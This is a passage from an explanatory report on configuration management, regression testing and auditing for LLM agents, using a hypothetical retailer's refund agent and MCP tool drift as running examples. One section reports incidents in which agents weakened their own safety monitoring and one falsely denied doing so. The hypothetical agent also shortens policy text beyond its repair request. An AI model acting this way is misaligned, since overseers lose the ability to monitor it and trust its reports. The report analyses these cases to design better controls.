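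GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. GPT-5 Thinking also did the grading and might have given higher scores to replies like its own, although people had checked the grading instructions against sample replies they labelled themselves.

The bigger limitation is that the suite has fewer than three conversations per clause on average. A model that broke a clause 63 per cent of the time would still pass three independent tests of it one time in twenty. Guo and Wolfe call the suite a "low-resolution view" and advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The suite also leaves out agents, which OpenAI tests separately. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside study, compared 16 models with the published guidelines of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and also reported significant and consistent discrepancies.

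Chan doubts that readers could interpret the difference between 95 and 98 per cent adherence, and warns that pressure to publish such figures could lead developers to write vaguer specs. He also suggests that companies building on a model should write their own specs, since they know what their product is for. The retailer with the refund agent could write a spec more easily than OpenAI could, because its agent has only one job.

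| Clause in the retailer's specification | How to verify it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Never refund more than the customer paid | A check in the refund tool's code | Strong; the code can block the payment |
| Look up the order before deciding | Search the run records for the tool call | Strong for the runs examined |
| Grant requests made within thirty days of delivery | Stored requests with known answers | An error rate, with a margin that depends on the number of requests |
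| Explain refusals politely | A person or a grading model applies a rubric | Depends on the grader |
| Use good judgement where the policy is silent | Several people review the decisions | Weak; the reviewers may disagree |

Clauses about actions are the most useful to an auditor. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) gives the example of asking an agent in English, Chinese and German for events in Munich. The tester only has to confirm that the agent called the right tool with the right city, and needn't judge the reply in each language. Clauses about format are also easy to check and can reveal failures that an average score hides. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) tested a series of Claude models against written "production contracts" in a small, manual trial. One model wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and others added explanations to a reply that was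 supposed to contain only code.

Instead of writing the clauses, a retailer could specify a threshold, such as 85 per cent correct decisions on version 7 of its test set. This is precise and can be checked by anyone with the test set. But the test set then becomes the specification, and an agent can meet it while mishandling every kind of customer the set leaves out.

### Retesting only what changed

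Suppose the retailer edits one tool description after the refund agent has passed its audit. Under the Department of Defense's rule, the retailer wouldn't have to repeat the audit. Each change proposal lists the checks the change needs, and "only the verifications specified" in the proposal are compulsory. These can be anything between a short analysis of the new design's similarity to the old one and a long programme of tests.

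The rule depends on whoever writes the list being able to tell how far the effects of a change will spread. An engineer who changes a valve can trace its effects through the pipes and wires, but the sentences in a prompt have no comparable connections to follow.

In 2015 engineers at Google summed up their experience with models that combine many input signals as "changing anything changes everything". If a shop predicts purchases from customers' age, location and past orders, and then starts recording location differently, retraining can also change the weight the model gives to age. Editing a prompt doesn't retrain the model, but it can have a similar effect because the model processes its whole context together. Lin and Liu (2026) explain in *Instruction Bleed* that a heading in a prompt is only a writing convention and doesn't stop the text under it from influencing how the model handles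 the text under another heading.

Lin and Liu tested this on an agent that scores how well a candidate's CV matches a job. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 12 job descriptions, three times under each condition. When they added an irrelevant job category to a shared rules file, the average match score rose from 2.72 to 2.89 on a five-point scale, with a 95 per cent interval for the rise of 0.03 to 0.31. Adding 200 lines about evaluating recipes had no detectable effect, nor did reformatting. None of the agent's recommendations changed.

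This is weak evidence that unrelated parts interfere with each other. The interval barely excludes zero, and Lin and Liu chose the match score because it depends most directly on the table they had edited, so the two parts were somewhat related. Their survey of current practice is more troubling, because none of the four open-source agent systems they examined automatically tested what its prompts made the model do.

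Models are sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the prompts in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. The most damaging change to individual words, such as typos or extra spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7. These figures overstate the effect of a typical edit, since each is the worst of several, and GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning. The paper also set out to imitate the noise in what real users type, so its results bear more on customers' messy input than on managers' edits to prompts.

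The clearest evidence against local effects comes from changes to an agent's code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system, a reasoning model reads the log of one failed task and proposes an improvement, which a coding agent then makes to an agent's code. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed the system's logs and found that a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6, so the total score barely moved while roughly a fifth of the results changed. Each agent took each test only once, so some of those changes were due to chance. But across 145 edits, the revised agent solved the failed task that had prompted the edit 8.3 per cent of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6 per cent of the time. Knowing what an edit was supposed to fix therefore did not detectably help predict what it would fix. The system does ask for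 general improvements, which may partly explain this, but checks chosen according to each edit's purpose would have covered the wrong tasks.

Changes to weights can also affect behavior they weren't meant to change. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) examined models after researchers edited particular facts in them. Standard personality tests showed almost no change, but a wider search of the models' replies found dozens of differences, including promotional content and occasional hate speech.

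The Google engineers' phrase is too strong if taken literally, because it would make every change equally suspect, and two of Lin and Liu's three edits had no effect they could measure. Even so, testers can't rely on the purpose of an edit to produce a short list of things worth checking. The department's rule also comes from a field where a complete retest might mean launching another missile. By contrast, if a refund conversation takes five model calls of 10,000 tokens each, rerunning 1,000 stored conversations uses 50 million tokens, which would cost $100 at $2 per million tokens. At that price, the retailer can afford to rerun everything after every edit. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends roughly this, with a fixed set of important cases that runs automatically whenever the model, a prompt, the ranking of search results or much of the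 document collection changes.

When tests are expensive to run, an operator can start with a sample. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups similar tests into slices on which the old version mostly succeeds or mostly fails. After a change, it runs a few tests from each slice, measures how the agent's working pattern has shifted, and ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse. On software-repair tasks, this found the slices that had got worse sooner than checking in random order. As with other partial retests, the operator avoids running every test, but here the choice of what to test first is based on how the new version behaves.

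*Chronicle* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of checking a fix for one known failure, by replaying the recorded run with one component changed and everything else held fixed. The retailer could use this method to try a new prompt on the kettle conversation, but the replay wouldn't reveal problems the prompt caused in other conversations.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic learned from complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 how widely the effects of a prompt edit can spread. It blamed three changes, all in the software and instructions around the models.

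| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic made the first change knowingly. At the "high" setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests showed that "medium" was much faster and gave slightly worse results on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default and notified users in the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and after more complaints the company restored "high". Anthropic had measured the loss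 correctly but misjudged how much users would mind it, which in the Department of Defense's terms is a fault in the specification.

The second change contained a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but increasingly without any record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the service from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster.

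This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The company describes idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison had 11 open when he read the account, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions. Tests based on how their developers work can miss ways that other people ordinarily use the product.

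The third change bears most directly on partial retesting. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no decline in the evaluations Anthropic had chosen to run. After the release, its engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The instruction, in combination with other prompt changes, had made the agent worse at programming, so Anthropic removed it.

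The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither employees' use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had gone from studying code before changing it to editing it straight away. The postmortem doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms match. Another user reported that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Comparing the live prompt with the record would have settled whether they were.

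Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the intended model. More employees will use the same build as the public. Any change that might make the agent less capable will go through a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual release.

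In effect, Anthropic has given up partial retesting for this prompt.

### How many tests a small drop needs

A broader set of evaluations helps only if each one is large enough. Anthropic didn't publish the starting score or the number of tests behind its 3 per cent drop, so suppose that an agent used to complete 85 per cent of tasks and now completes 82 per cent. If testers give each version its own independent sample of tasks, the number of tasks per version is:

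n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size (its power). With 0.85 and 0.82, the expression in square brackets is 0.1275 + 0.1476, or 0.2751. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.0009 gives about 2,400 tasks per version.

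Two samples of 500 tasks would detect a three-point fall only about one time in four, so a report of "no regressions" from a test of that size is weak evidence that no such fall occurred. An auditor should arguably ask instead for evidence that the new version is no more than three points worse. If the two versions are equally good, showing this takes about 1,750 tasks each, at a one-sided 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power.

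Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number, because tasks that both versions pass or both fail no longer add noise to the comparison. Let b be the share of tasks that only the old version passes and c the share that only the new one passes. Then:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If the success rate falls from 85 to 82 per cent, the share of tasks the new version breaks is 3 percentage points larger than the share it repairs. Detecting that fall takes about 780 tasks if the new version breaks 6 per cent and repairs 3 per cent, but about 520 if it breaks 4.5 per cent and repairs 1.5 per cent.

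Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed by much less when an edit changes many results in both directions. In He's logs, about 22 per cent of results changed between one agent and the next. At that rate, a paired test still needs more than 1,900 tasks to detect a three-point fall. Some of the changes come from random variation in outputs, which testers can reduce by running each task several times and averaging the results.

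Testing a slice of the requests, such as late returns, can also make a fall in performance easier to detect. A three-point fall overall could be a fall from 85 to 55 per cent on late returns, if they make up one tenth of requests, with no change in the rest. A test of late returns alone would need only about 33 requests per version to detect that. Muse and colleagues also favour testing by slices, because one failed test may be chance and an average over the whole set can hide which behaviour got worse. But the team has to choose the slices before seeing the results. If it checks twenty of them at the 5 per cent level, it should expect one false alarm on average when nothing has changed.

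### Staged rollout as a continuing audit

Software companies would reply that they don't need to rely this heavily on tests before release. They can give a new version to a small share of users, compare the results with everyone else's, and expand or withdraw it accordingly. A retailer can restore its previous prompt within seconds, whereas a missile's examiners had to decide before delivery.

Real traffic includes cases that test authors don't think of, such as, here, plenty of idle Claude Code sessions. It also provides a large sample. Suppose the retailer handles 10,000 refund conversations a day and uses the new prompt in a tenth of them. If the new prompt raises complaints from 2 to 2.5 per cent of conversations, the retailer has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise in a little over eight days. By then the new prompt will have caused about 40 extra complaints, compared with about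 400 over the same period if every conversation had used it.

Live conversations don't come with correct answers, however, so the retailer has to rely on complaints, appeals or a sample that people check by hand. Complaints miss customers who give up quietly, and ratings can mislead, as they did when users liked the flattering GPT-4o update. A commenter quoted by InfoQ says that a person notices straight away when Claude Code does worse, but in an unattended pipeline the damage may surface only several tasks later.

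A small first stage is also poor protection against rare but serious failures. If the agent sends one parcel in 10,000 to a stranger, the 1,000 conversations on the first day will probably include no such case. For actions it can't undo, the retailer would do better to put limits in the tool code, where they apply to every conversation.

Gradual release works best with one change at a time and a comparison group that stays on the old version. The first two of Anthropic's three changes overlapped, and the company had to separate their effects afterwards. Companies that release changes every day can assign each one to users at random, independently of the others. They can then measure each change's effect, but many combinations are in use at once.

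Monitoring should continue after the rollout, because a hosted model can change even when the retailer has changed nothing. In the trial of production contracts, Sonnet 4's database code passed every test one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next. *Test Before You Deploy* suggests that the cause was a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, though a single failure could equally be chance. If the retailer ran the same few hundred stored requests every night, it could distinguish a change from chance within days if the change was large, or within weeks if it was small.

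Rollout and monitoring continue to produce evidence for the fourth premise after the approval. If the retailer wants to show in June what supported an approval in April, the April record should include the version of the specification and the test set, the number of requests, and the smallest drop the tests could reliably have detected. The retailer should then add the results of each rollout stage as they come in, under the hash of the manifest that was live at the time.

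## Why agents do not fit the standard model

Filing each test result under the manifest live at the time assumes that a manifest stays live long enough to be tested. An agent that discovers tools, writes notes for itself and hands work to other models may run on a different set of parts in every conversation. Quessadda-Vial argues that classical configuration management works well for fairly stable things such as source code and release packages, but doesn't explicitly address parts created while a system is running.

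The procedures in the standards depend on five assumptions, which they mostly leave unstated:

1. People can list the items before anyone uses the system. Without a list, there is nothing to baseline.
2. Items change only through an authorised process, so there is an approval behind every difference between two baselines.
3. Items stay fixed between those changes, including the ones that come from suppliers. Otherwise an audit could be out of date the next day.
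4. Operating the system is distinct from modifying it. A crew that launches a missile doesn't alter its design by doing so.
5. An identifiable person owns each item and can answer for it.

The refund agent already fit these assumptions poorly in April, when it had a memory file and a hosted model. Suppose the retailer has since given it more freedom.

### One Tuesday in November

By November the agent gets parcel-tracking data from a server that the courier runs. It can load skills (folders of written procedures for particular kinds of cases) and start sub-agents (separate model sessions with their own instructions). A router sends each conversation to one of two models, and the agent is allowed to edit its own loop program to fix faults. At 8 a.m. on a Tuesday, a manager approves a manifest that covers every part the retailer can see.

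| Time | Event | What now differs from the manifest | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.40 | The courier rewords its tracking tool's description, so that "delivery date" becomes "shipping date" | Tool description | Nobody at the retailer |
| 11.05 | The agent loads the damaged-goods skill, which a warehouse manager edited ten minutes earlier | Skill | The warehouse manager, informally |
| 13.20 | The agent writes a note that small appliances often come back used | Memory | Nobody |
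| 14.10 | The agent starts a sub-agent to examine customers' photographs and writes its instructions | A prompt that did not exist at 8 a.m. | Nobody |
| 15.30 | Traffic rises, and the router sends short conversations to the smaller model | The model in use for those conversations | Whoever set up the router |
| 16.45 | The agent cures a time-out by shortening the policy passages that the model reads | Scaffolding | An engineer asked for the repair, but not for shorter passages |

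At 5 p.m. a customer asks for a refund on a toaster that arrived twenty days ago, and the agent refuses. Any of the six events could be the reason, and none of them went to the change board. An engineer who looked up Tuesday's manifest would find an accurate record of the configuration the agent had stopped using at 9.40.

### Listing the parts in advance

The courier's tool reaches the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to outside tools, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The project behind it, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits in July. Tool discovery works roughly like this:

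1. The agent's loop program sends the server a request called `tools/list`.
2. The server returns the name, description and input format of each tool.
3. The loop program adds these to the text that the model reads.
4. The model picks a tool, and the loop program sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs.
5. The server runs its own code and returns the result.

The retailer's code may contain only the server's address, in which case the tools are unknown until the program requests a list of them. In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user described three common kinds of server that reveal their tools in stages. Some register the full set only after the agent requests it, some after the user logs in, and others after detecting the type of project the user is working on. The thread was a complaint that the editor ignored tools that appeared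 mid-session. A configuration manager might prefer that behaviour, because it keeps the set of tools fixed during a session.

The current Model Context Protocol specification, dated 28 July 2026, limits this practice. The tool list may depend on the user's credentials, but it must not vary between connections or change as a side effect of an earlier request on the same connection (*Tools*, 2026). An auditor can now request the list separately and expect to see what the agent sees, at least for the moment.

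Plug-ins pose a similar problem in ordinary engineering. Browsers and editors have long loaded plug-ins that their makers had never seen, and companies manage this by controlling the interface and keeping a list of permitted plug-ins. The retailer could do the same by permitting the courier's tracking tool and having the loop program drop everything else the server offers. Skills are even easier to control because they are files. The retailer can hash the whole folder at 8 a.m. Nobody knows which skills the model will load that day, but the loop program can record each one as the model loads it.

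The comparison fails for sub-agents, because the main agent writes their instructions as it works. A shop's website also generates a new database query for every search, and nobody puts those queries under configuration control. The shop instead controls the template that produces them, which confines each query to a form that engineers can test, with gaps for the search terms. No template confines the instructions that the refund agent writes for its sub-agent. It could tell the sub-agent to look for signs of wear, or to assume that any damage is the customer's fault. The second instruction would change the returns policy for that customer.

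### Changes that the system makes without authority

The agent shortened the policy passages to carry out an instruction to fix the time-outs. OpenAI disclosed more serious cases of this kind in October 2026. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents in which agents doing routine work weakened the company's internal safety monitoring. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and both took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user that it had not done so.

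In configuration management terms, the system itself made an unauthorised change to a controlled item in each incident. In the night-time edit to Grok's prompt, by contrast, a person bypassed a review process. OpenAI's agents treated an instruction about one thing as approval for another. A rule requiring agents to get permission first might not have stopped them, since they had apparently concluded that they already had it. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no "satisfying explanation". Two incidents are too few to show how often agents do this.

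The false denial is a problem for status accounting. If an operator builds its change record from agents' own summaries of their work, the record will be wrong in the cases an investigator most needs to find. Comparing the files before and after the work would be much safer.

The best reply is that people also misread instructions and exceed their authority, and companies rely on permissions to limit the damage. An agent whose account cannot write to the monitoring system cannot disable it, however it interprets its instructions. Permissions like this cover most of what an operator would want to protect.

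An agent that edits its own loop program differs from self-updating software such as a browser, because the agent both writes the change and installs it. A browser replaces its own code every few weeks without anyone at the user's company reading the changes, but people at the publisher decided to release that code. The company has accepted the publisher's updates in advance, and the browser checks the publisher's signature before it installs one. To separate the release decision from installation in the same way, the retailer would have to let the agent only propose edits, and have a program outside the agent's control install them after a colleague approves.

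Even updates from a publisher can change an agent a good deal. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who kept the model fixed across 35 releases of the scaffolding around it. Tokens per task rose by more than 70 per cent, with no significant gain in the share of tasks solved. An operator that fixed the model's version but accepted every scaffolding update would have ended up with a much more expensive agent.

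### How a supplier's tool changes

MCP identifies a tool by its name within a server, and a tool's definition has no field for a version. The description, inputs and code of the courier's tool can therefore change on Wednesday while its name stays the same. The project's guide for Python developers, Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, states, "A server's catalog is not fixed."

A server that supports change notices should send one when its list of tools changes, but only to programs that have opened a stream and asked for that kind of notice. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), if the server runs on the user's own machine and the connection drops, the program has to ask again because the server keeps no record of earlier subscriptions. In the sample code from Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes*, the program responds to a notice by fetching the new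 list and printing the number of tools, with no approval step, though a developer could add one.

Programs can also keep a copy of the list for a period that the server suggests, which is five minutes in the specification's examples. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this a "freshness hint" and lets servers change the list before the period ends. If the retailer's program fetched the list at 9.38, it could have kept using the courier's old wording until 9.43. Long lists arrive in pages that are not guaranteed to be consistent with each other. A program that reads one page before an update and the next page after it gets a list that the server never had.

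None of these mechanisms detects a change to a tool's code if the tool's description stays the same. If the tool started returning a different date, for example, a record of the tool list would still match the one from the morning.

The router replaces an even more influential part, the model. Routers typically send requests that look easy to a cheaper model. A router is useful only because its models differ, whereas a load balancer sends each request to whichever machine has room, and its machines are supposed to be interchangeable. The retailer can still baseline both models and the routing rule, test the agent on each model, and record which one handled each conversation. If the provider runs the router, the model name in the reply may be the retailer's only evidence of which model was used.

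### How often tools and instruction files change

Five papers from 2026 measured change in MCP servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan) compared successive versions of entries in the protocol's public registry, and *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti) examined 120 snapshots of the same registry. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues) traced tools in published packages from the first version to the latest, and separately tested remote servers every week. *Exposed by Design* scanned for servers open to the internet. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) repeatedly tested tools on servers pinned to a fixed version.

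| Source | Sample | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 8,900 registry servers with more than one version | September 2025 to August 2026 | 51.1% changed their description, packages or address; 4.2% moved to another host under the same name |
| Bharti | 19,099 registry servers | 89 days | 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days; 3.3% changed their description |
| Liu and colleagues | 515 servers with 9,273 versions | First version to latest | 32.5% of the original tools changed and 22.1% disappeared |
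| Liu and colleagues | Remote servers from 1,869 repositories | 12 weeks | The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% |
| *Exposed by Design* | 464 internet-facing servers | 3 days | 41.6% were missing from the next scan |
| Chen and colleagues | 59 tools on 16 servers | 11 weeks | 7 tools gave different responses |

Kraishan's 51 per cent and Bharti's 12 per cent differ partly because Kraishan's figure leaves out the majority of servers, which had published only one version. With those included, about 21 per cent of servers changed, close to the 19 per cent that Bharti measured over 89 days. Changes were also concentrated in a few servers. Among the servers that Bharti observed often enough to judge, three-quarters never changed, while the most active 5 per cent accounted for 61 per cent of all changes.

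An operator connected to many servers would still see regular changes. At Bharti's monthly rate, ten servers picked at random would have about a 72 per cent chance of at least one registry entry changing within 30 days.

The registry is a poor guide to what a model reads. Its descriptions are at most 100 characters long, and none of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected contains a tool definition. Kraishan thinks most of the 370 servers that moved to a new host did so as part of routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a connected program can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

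The package histories are closer to what models read, and they show that more than half of the original tools had changed or gone. They cover each server's whole life, so they don't give a monthly rate. A missing tool at least causes an error, whereas an agent may keep using a changed tool and perform worse. Liu and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite 123 servers to imitate real updates. In one case, a train-ticket tool gained a minimum-price setting and a fuller description of how to name the departure station. Across 201 tasks, GPT-5.4's completion score fell by 13.7 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4 per cent. Adding and modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones had almost no effect. Ordinary updates might do less harm than these simulated ones.

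Fixing a tool's version number helps, but it doesn't guarantee unchanged results. In a small sample, Chen and colleagues fixed the versions of all 59 tools, and seven still changed their responses. Some variation is legitimate, since a weather tool should give different answers in July and October.

Coding agents read instruction files, often with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, to learn how a project works. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined the histories of 155 AGENTS.md files. Half had never changed, 23 per cent had changed once, and 21 per cent had changed between two and seven times. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes more active maintenance in a larger sample, which *Agent Skill Evolution* puts at 2,303 files in 1,925 repositories. Developers updated these files in bursts, with days between edits, and mostly added text and deleted little. The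 median update to a Claude Code file added 57 words.

Such edits can alter an agent's behaviour directly. One, in the logging program rsyslog, had the commit message "Agent shall no longer call stylecheck.sh". But each edit is a commit with an author and a date, so instruction files fit the standards quite well, even when people edit them often. There is less evidence for skills. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) excludes them, along with fragments that the main file imports.

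### Memory and the difference between use and modification

The agent's note about small appliances fits the standards less well than anything the courier did. The agent wrote the note while handling refunds, so it had a new rule by the time the next customer with a toaster arrived. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that something an agent stores in one session can influence its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later.

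Sending every note to the change board would be impractical. If the retailer handles 10,000 refund conversations a day and the agent writes a note after one in a hundred, the memory file gets 100 new versions a day. A board that spent two minutes on each note would need more than three hours a day.

Database engineers can reasonably reply that an agent's memory is just another database. A bank's balances change all day, and nobody calls each payment a configuration change. The bank controls the program and the layout of its tables, and uses logs and backups to keep track of the contents.

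Some of the notes are data. A note that the customer with order 5512 has sent a photograph affects only that order. But a note that small appliances often come back used may affect everyone who returns one, so it works more like a table of refund limits, which a careful company would treat as configuration even though it is stored in a database. The agent writes both kinds of note in plain English in the same file, and the model reads them together with its instructions. A program can't reliably sort them, because whether a sentence acts as a rule depends on how the model responds to it.

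### Finding an owner

Instruction files usually have an obvious owner. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that the top author's average share of ownership ranged from 88.5 per cent for GitHub Copilot's files to 96.2 per cent for AGENTS.md files. These figures may overstate how often a file has an active maintainer, because a file that nobody has edited since its creation will normally have a single author. A file's author may also lack the authority to approve it.

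The courier's tool presumably has an owner too, but the retailer may not know who it is. Hardware buyers may not know who works at a valve maker either, but their contract makes the company answerable. Many MCP servers come with no such contract. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star on GitHub, which is similar to a bookmark, and 7,156 servers had no stars.

Nobody owns the sub-agent's instructions or the note about small appliances in the sense the standards require. The model wrote them, but the retailer can't hold a model accountable for them in June. Companies solve a similar problem with shared databases by naming one owner, even if thousands of people add entries. The retailer could make its head of customer service the owner of everything the agent writes. She would have the authority to delete a bad note, but to explain the notes she would need time to read a hundred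 new ones a day.

### Which assumptions a restricted agent can meet

The retailer could restore much of the standard model by limiting what the agent may do, but each limit has a price.

| Assumption | Restriction | What the retailer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| People can list the items before use | Permit only named tools and skills, and stop the agent writing prompts for sub-agents | Help with cases that nobody foresaw |
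| Items change only through an authorised process | Let the agent propose edits to its code, settings and monitoring, but not make them | Immediate repairs |
| Items stay fixed between changes | Run tools from local copies at fixed versions, and switch off the router | Suppliers' latest fixes, and savings on easy requests |
| Operating is distinct from modifying | Let the agent store facts about individual orders in set fields, but no general notes | Learning from one customer's case for the next |
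| A person owns each item | Name an employee for each tool, skill and store of agent-written text | That employee's time |

The agent could still do its job if its permissions were restricted and owners were named, so the assumptions about authority and ownership can be restored. The assumption that items stay fixed can be only partly restored. The retailer can hold a returns-policy search at one version, but a parcel-tracking tool needs the courier's live records, and the provider still controls the hosted model.

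The standard model assumes that people can list a system's parts beforehand and that using the system doesn't change it. Neither assumption holds for an agent that keeps all its abilities. Such an agent can write a new prompt for an unfamiliar case, which adds a part nobody could have listed, and it can learn a general lesson from one customer that changes how it treats the next. The retailer can satisfy the assumptions only by removing these abilities.

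That would be a small loss for refunds, because the returns policy is short and customers are better served if the agent applies it the same way all day. But a company that uses agents to rewrite a large program over several days would lose much of what it is paying for. The company would have to record those agents' configuration as it forms, because nobody could approve all of it beforehand.

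## Proposed configuration models for agents

An operator whose agent changes its own parts can record each configuration as it forms, freeze the parts, or let the agent change them within approved limits. The Tuesday in November when the refund agent wrongly refused a refund for a toaster is a good test of each approach and of the software and data formats that researchers have proposed.

### Freezing every part

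The strictest approach is to pin every version, lock the tool list and make the memory file read-only. At 9.40 the loop program would have hashed the courier's reworded tool description, found that it no longer matched the manifest, and dropped the tool. This would have prevented the agent from mistaking a shipping date for a delivery date, but the agent couldn't have tracked parcels until somebody approved the new wording. It would have used the damaged-goods skill as it stood at 8 a.m. and written no note about small appliances. The time-outs would have continued until an engineer fixed them.

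*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes Rel(AI)Build, a program that freezes part of a coding agent's configuration. It manages an agent's written definition much as programmers manage a third-party library. A registry stores each definition with its SHA-256 hash, and the program won't install a definition that doesn't match its hash. After installing one, it writes a lockfile that lists what it installed and includes a code computed from that list and a secret key. By default the key is stored on the developer's own machine, so the code reveals accidental edits, but any program running under the same user account could forge it.

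Rel(AI)Build also logs every change, with a hash on each line. Madatha calls the log "hash-chained", but in the published procedure each hash covers only its own line, so someone could delete a line, or edit it and recompute the hash, and the check would still pass. In a hash chain, each hash also covers the previous hash, so an operator that keeps the latest hash elsewhere can detect either change.

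A retailer could lift the freeze once a day. The agent would queue its proposed notes, an employee would approve or delete them in the evening, and the approved ones would join the next morning's baseline. The agent would learn a day late, which hardly matters for refunds. The employee would still have a hundred notes to read, though a program could group the near-duplicates first.

### Approving limits

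A change board can approve which tools an agent may call, which data it may read and what it may do without asking, instead of approving exact contents. Coding agents already work partly like this. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes how Claude Code checks that a file lies within the permitted project, applies an approval policy to decide whether an edit needs the user's confirmation, and then logs the change. Ordinary code can make these checks, so persuasive text in the model's context doesn't alter their outcome.

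*From Feature Variability to Agency Variability* (Alsegier, 2026) proposes a standard way to write such limits down. Its Agency Configuration Schema has nine groups of entries, which cover matters such as the agent's role, its data and memory, its tools and authority, human control, logging, and how it may change over time. For the refund agent, the retailer might permit refunds up to $100 and require approval for changes to delivery addresses.

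A constraint solver, a program that checks whether a set of rules can all hold at once, then rejects unsafe combinations. One of Alsegier's rules is:

write → audit AND rollback

An agent that can write to official records must therefore have an audit log and a way to undo its changes. Suppose the retailer adds the order-editing tool with a log but no undo function. Then "write" and "audit" are true but "rollback" is false, so the solver rejects the design and identifies the conflict. However, the check is reliable only if the labels are accurate. An employee might mark "rollback" as true because the software can restore an old address, even though it can't recall a parcel that has already gone to the wrong house.

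Alsegier specifies the algorithm but reports no deployed tool and no empirical test. The evidence is a worked example that scores five agents for managing a project portfolio from 0 to 3 in each of the nine groups. The totals range from 8 for an agent that writes executive summaries to 22 for one that supports decisions. These totals measure risk poorly because points for guardrails and accountability add to "exposure" just as points for authority do, so an operator could raise an agent's score by improving its logs.

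None of the limits so far would have prevented the toaster refusal. The agent used permitted tools and data, and it doesn't need authority to spend money to refuse a refund. The retailer would have to limit refusals too. It could require the agent to issue them through a separate tool, whose code looks up the delivery date and blocks any refusal based on lateness within thirty days of delivery. This works because code can check a date, but a similar check for whether a customer had damaged the toaster would be much harder to write.

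Alsegier proposes a monitor for such cases. At each step, the agent reports its goal, evidence and proposed action. Code compares the report with the limits, and a second model assesses whether the action suits the agent's role. A controller then permits the step, blocks it, requests clarification or refers it to a person. The monitor might have caught the refusal, but the second model can also make mistakes.

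### How far Rel(AI)Build enforces its limits

Madatha's software gives each coding agent one of five permission levels, from read-only to unrestricted. If a read-only agent's definition includes a command-line tool, the software does not produce a usable version. It also has a list of dangerous commands to block at every level, including ones used in past attacks on software suppliers.

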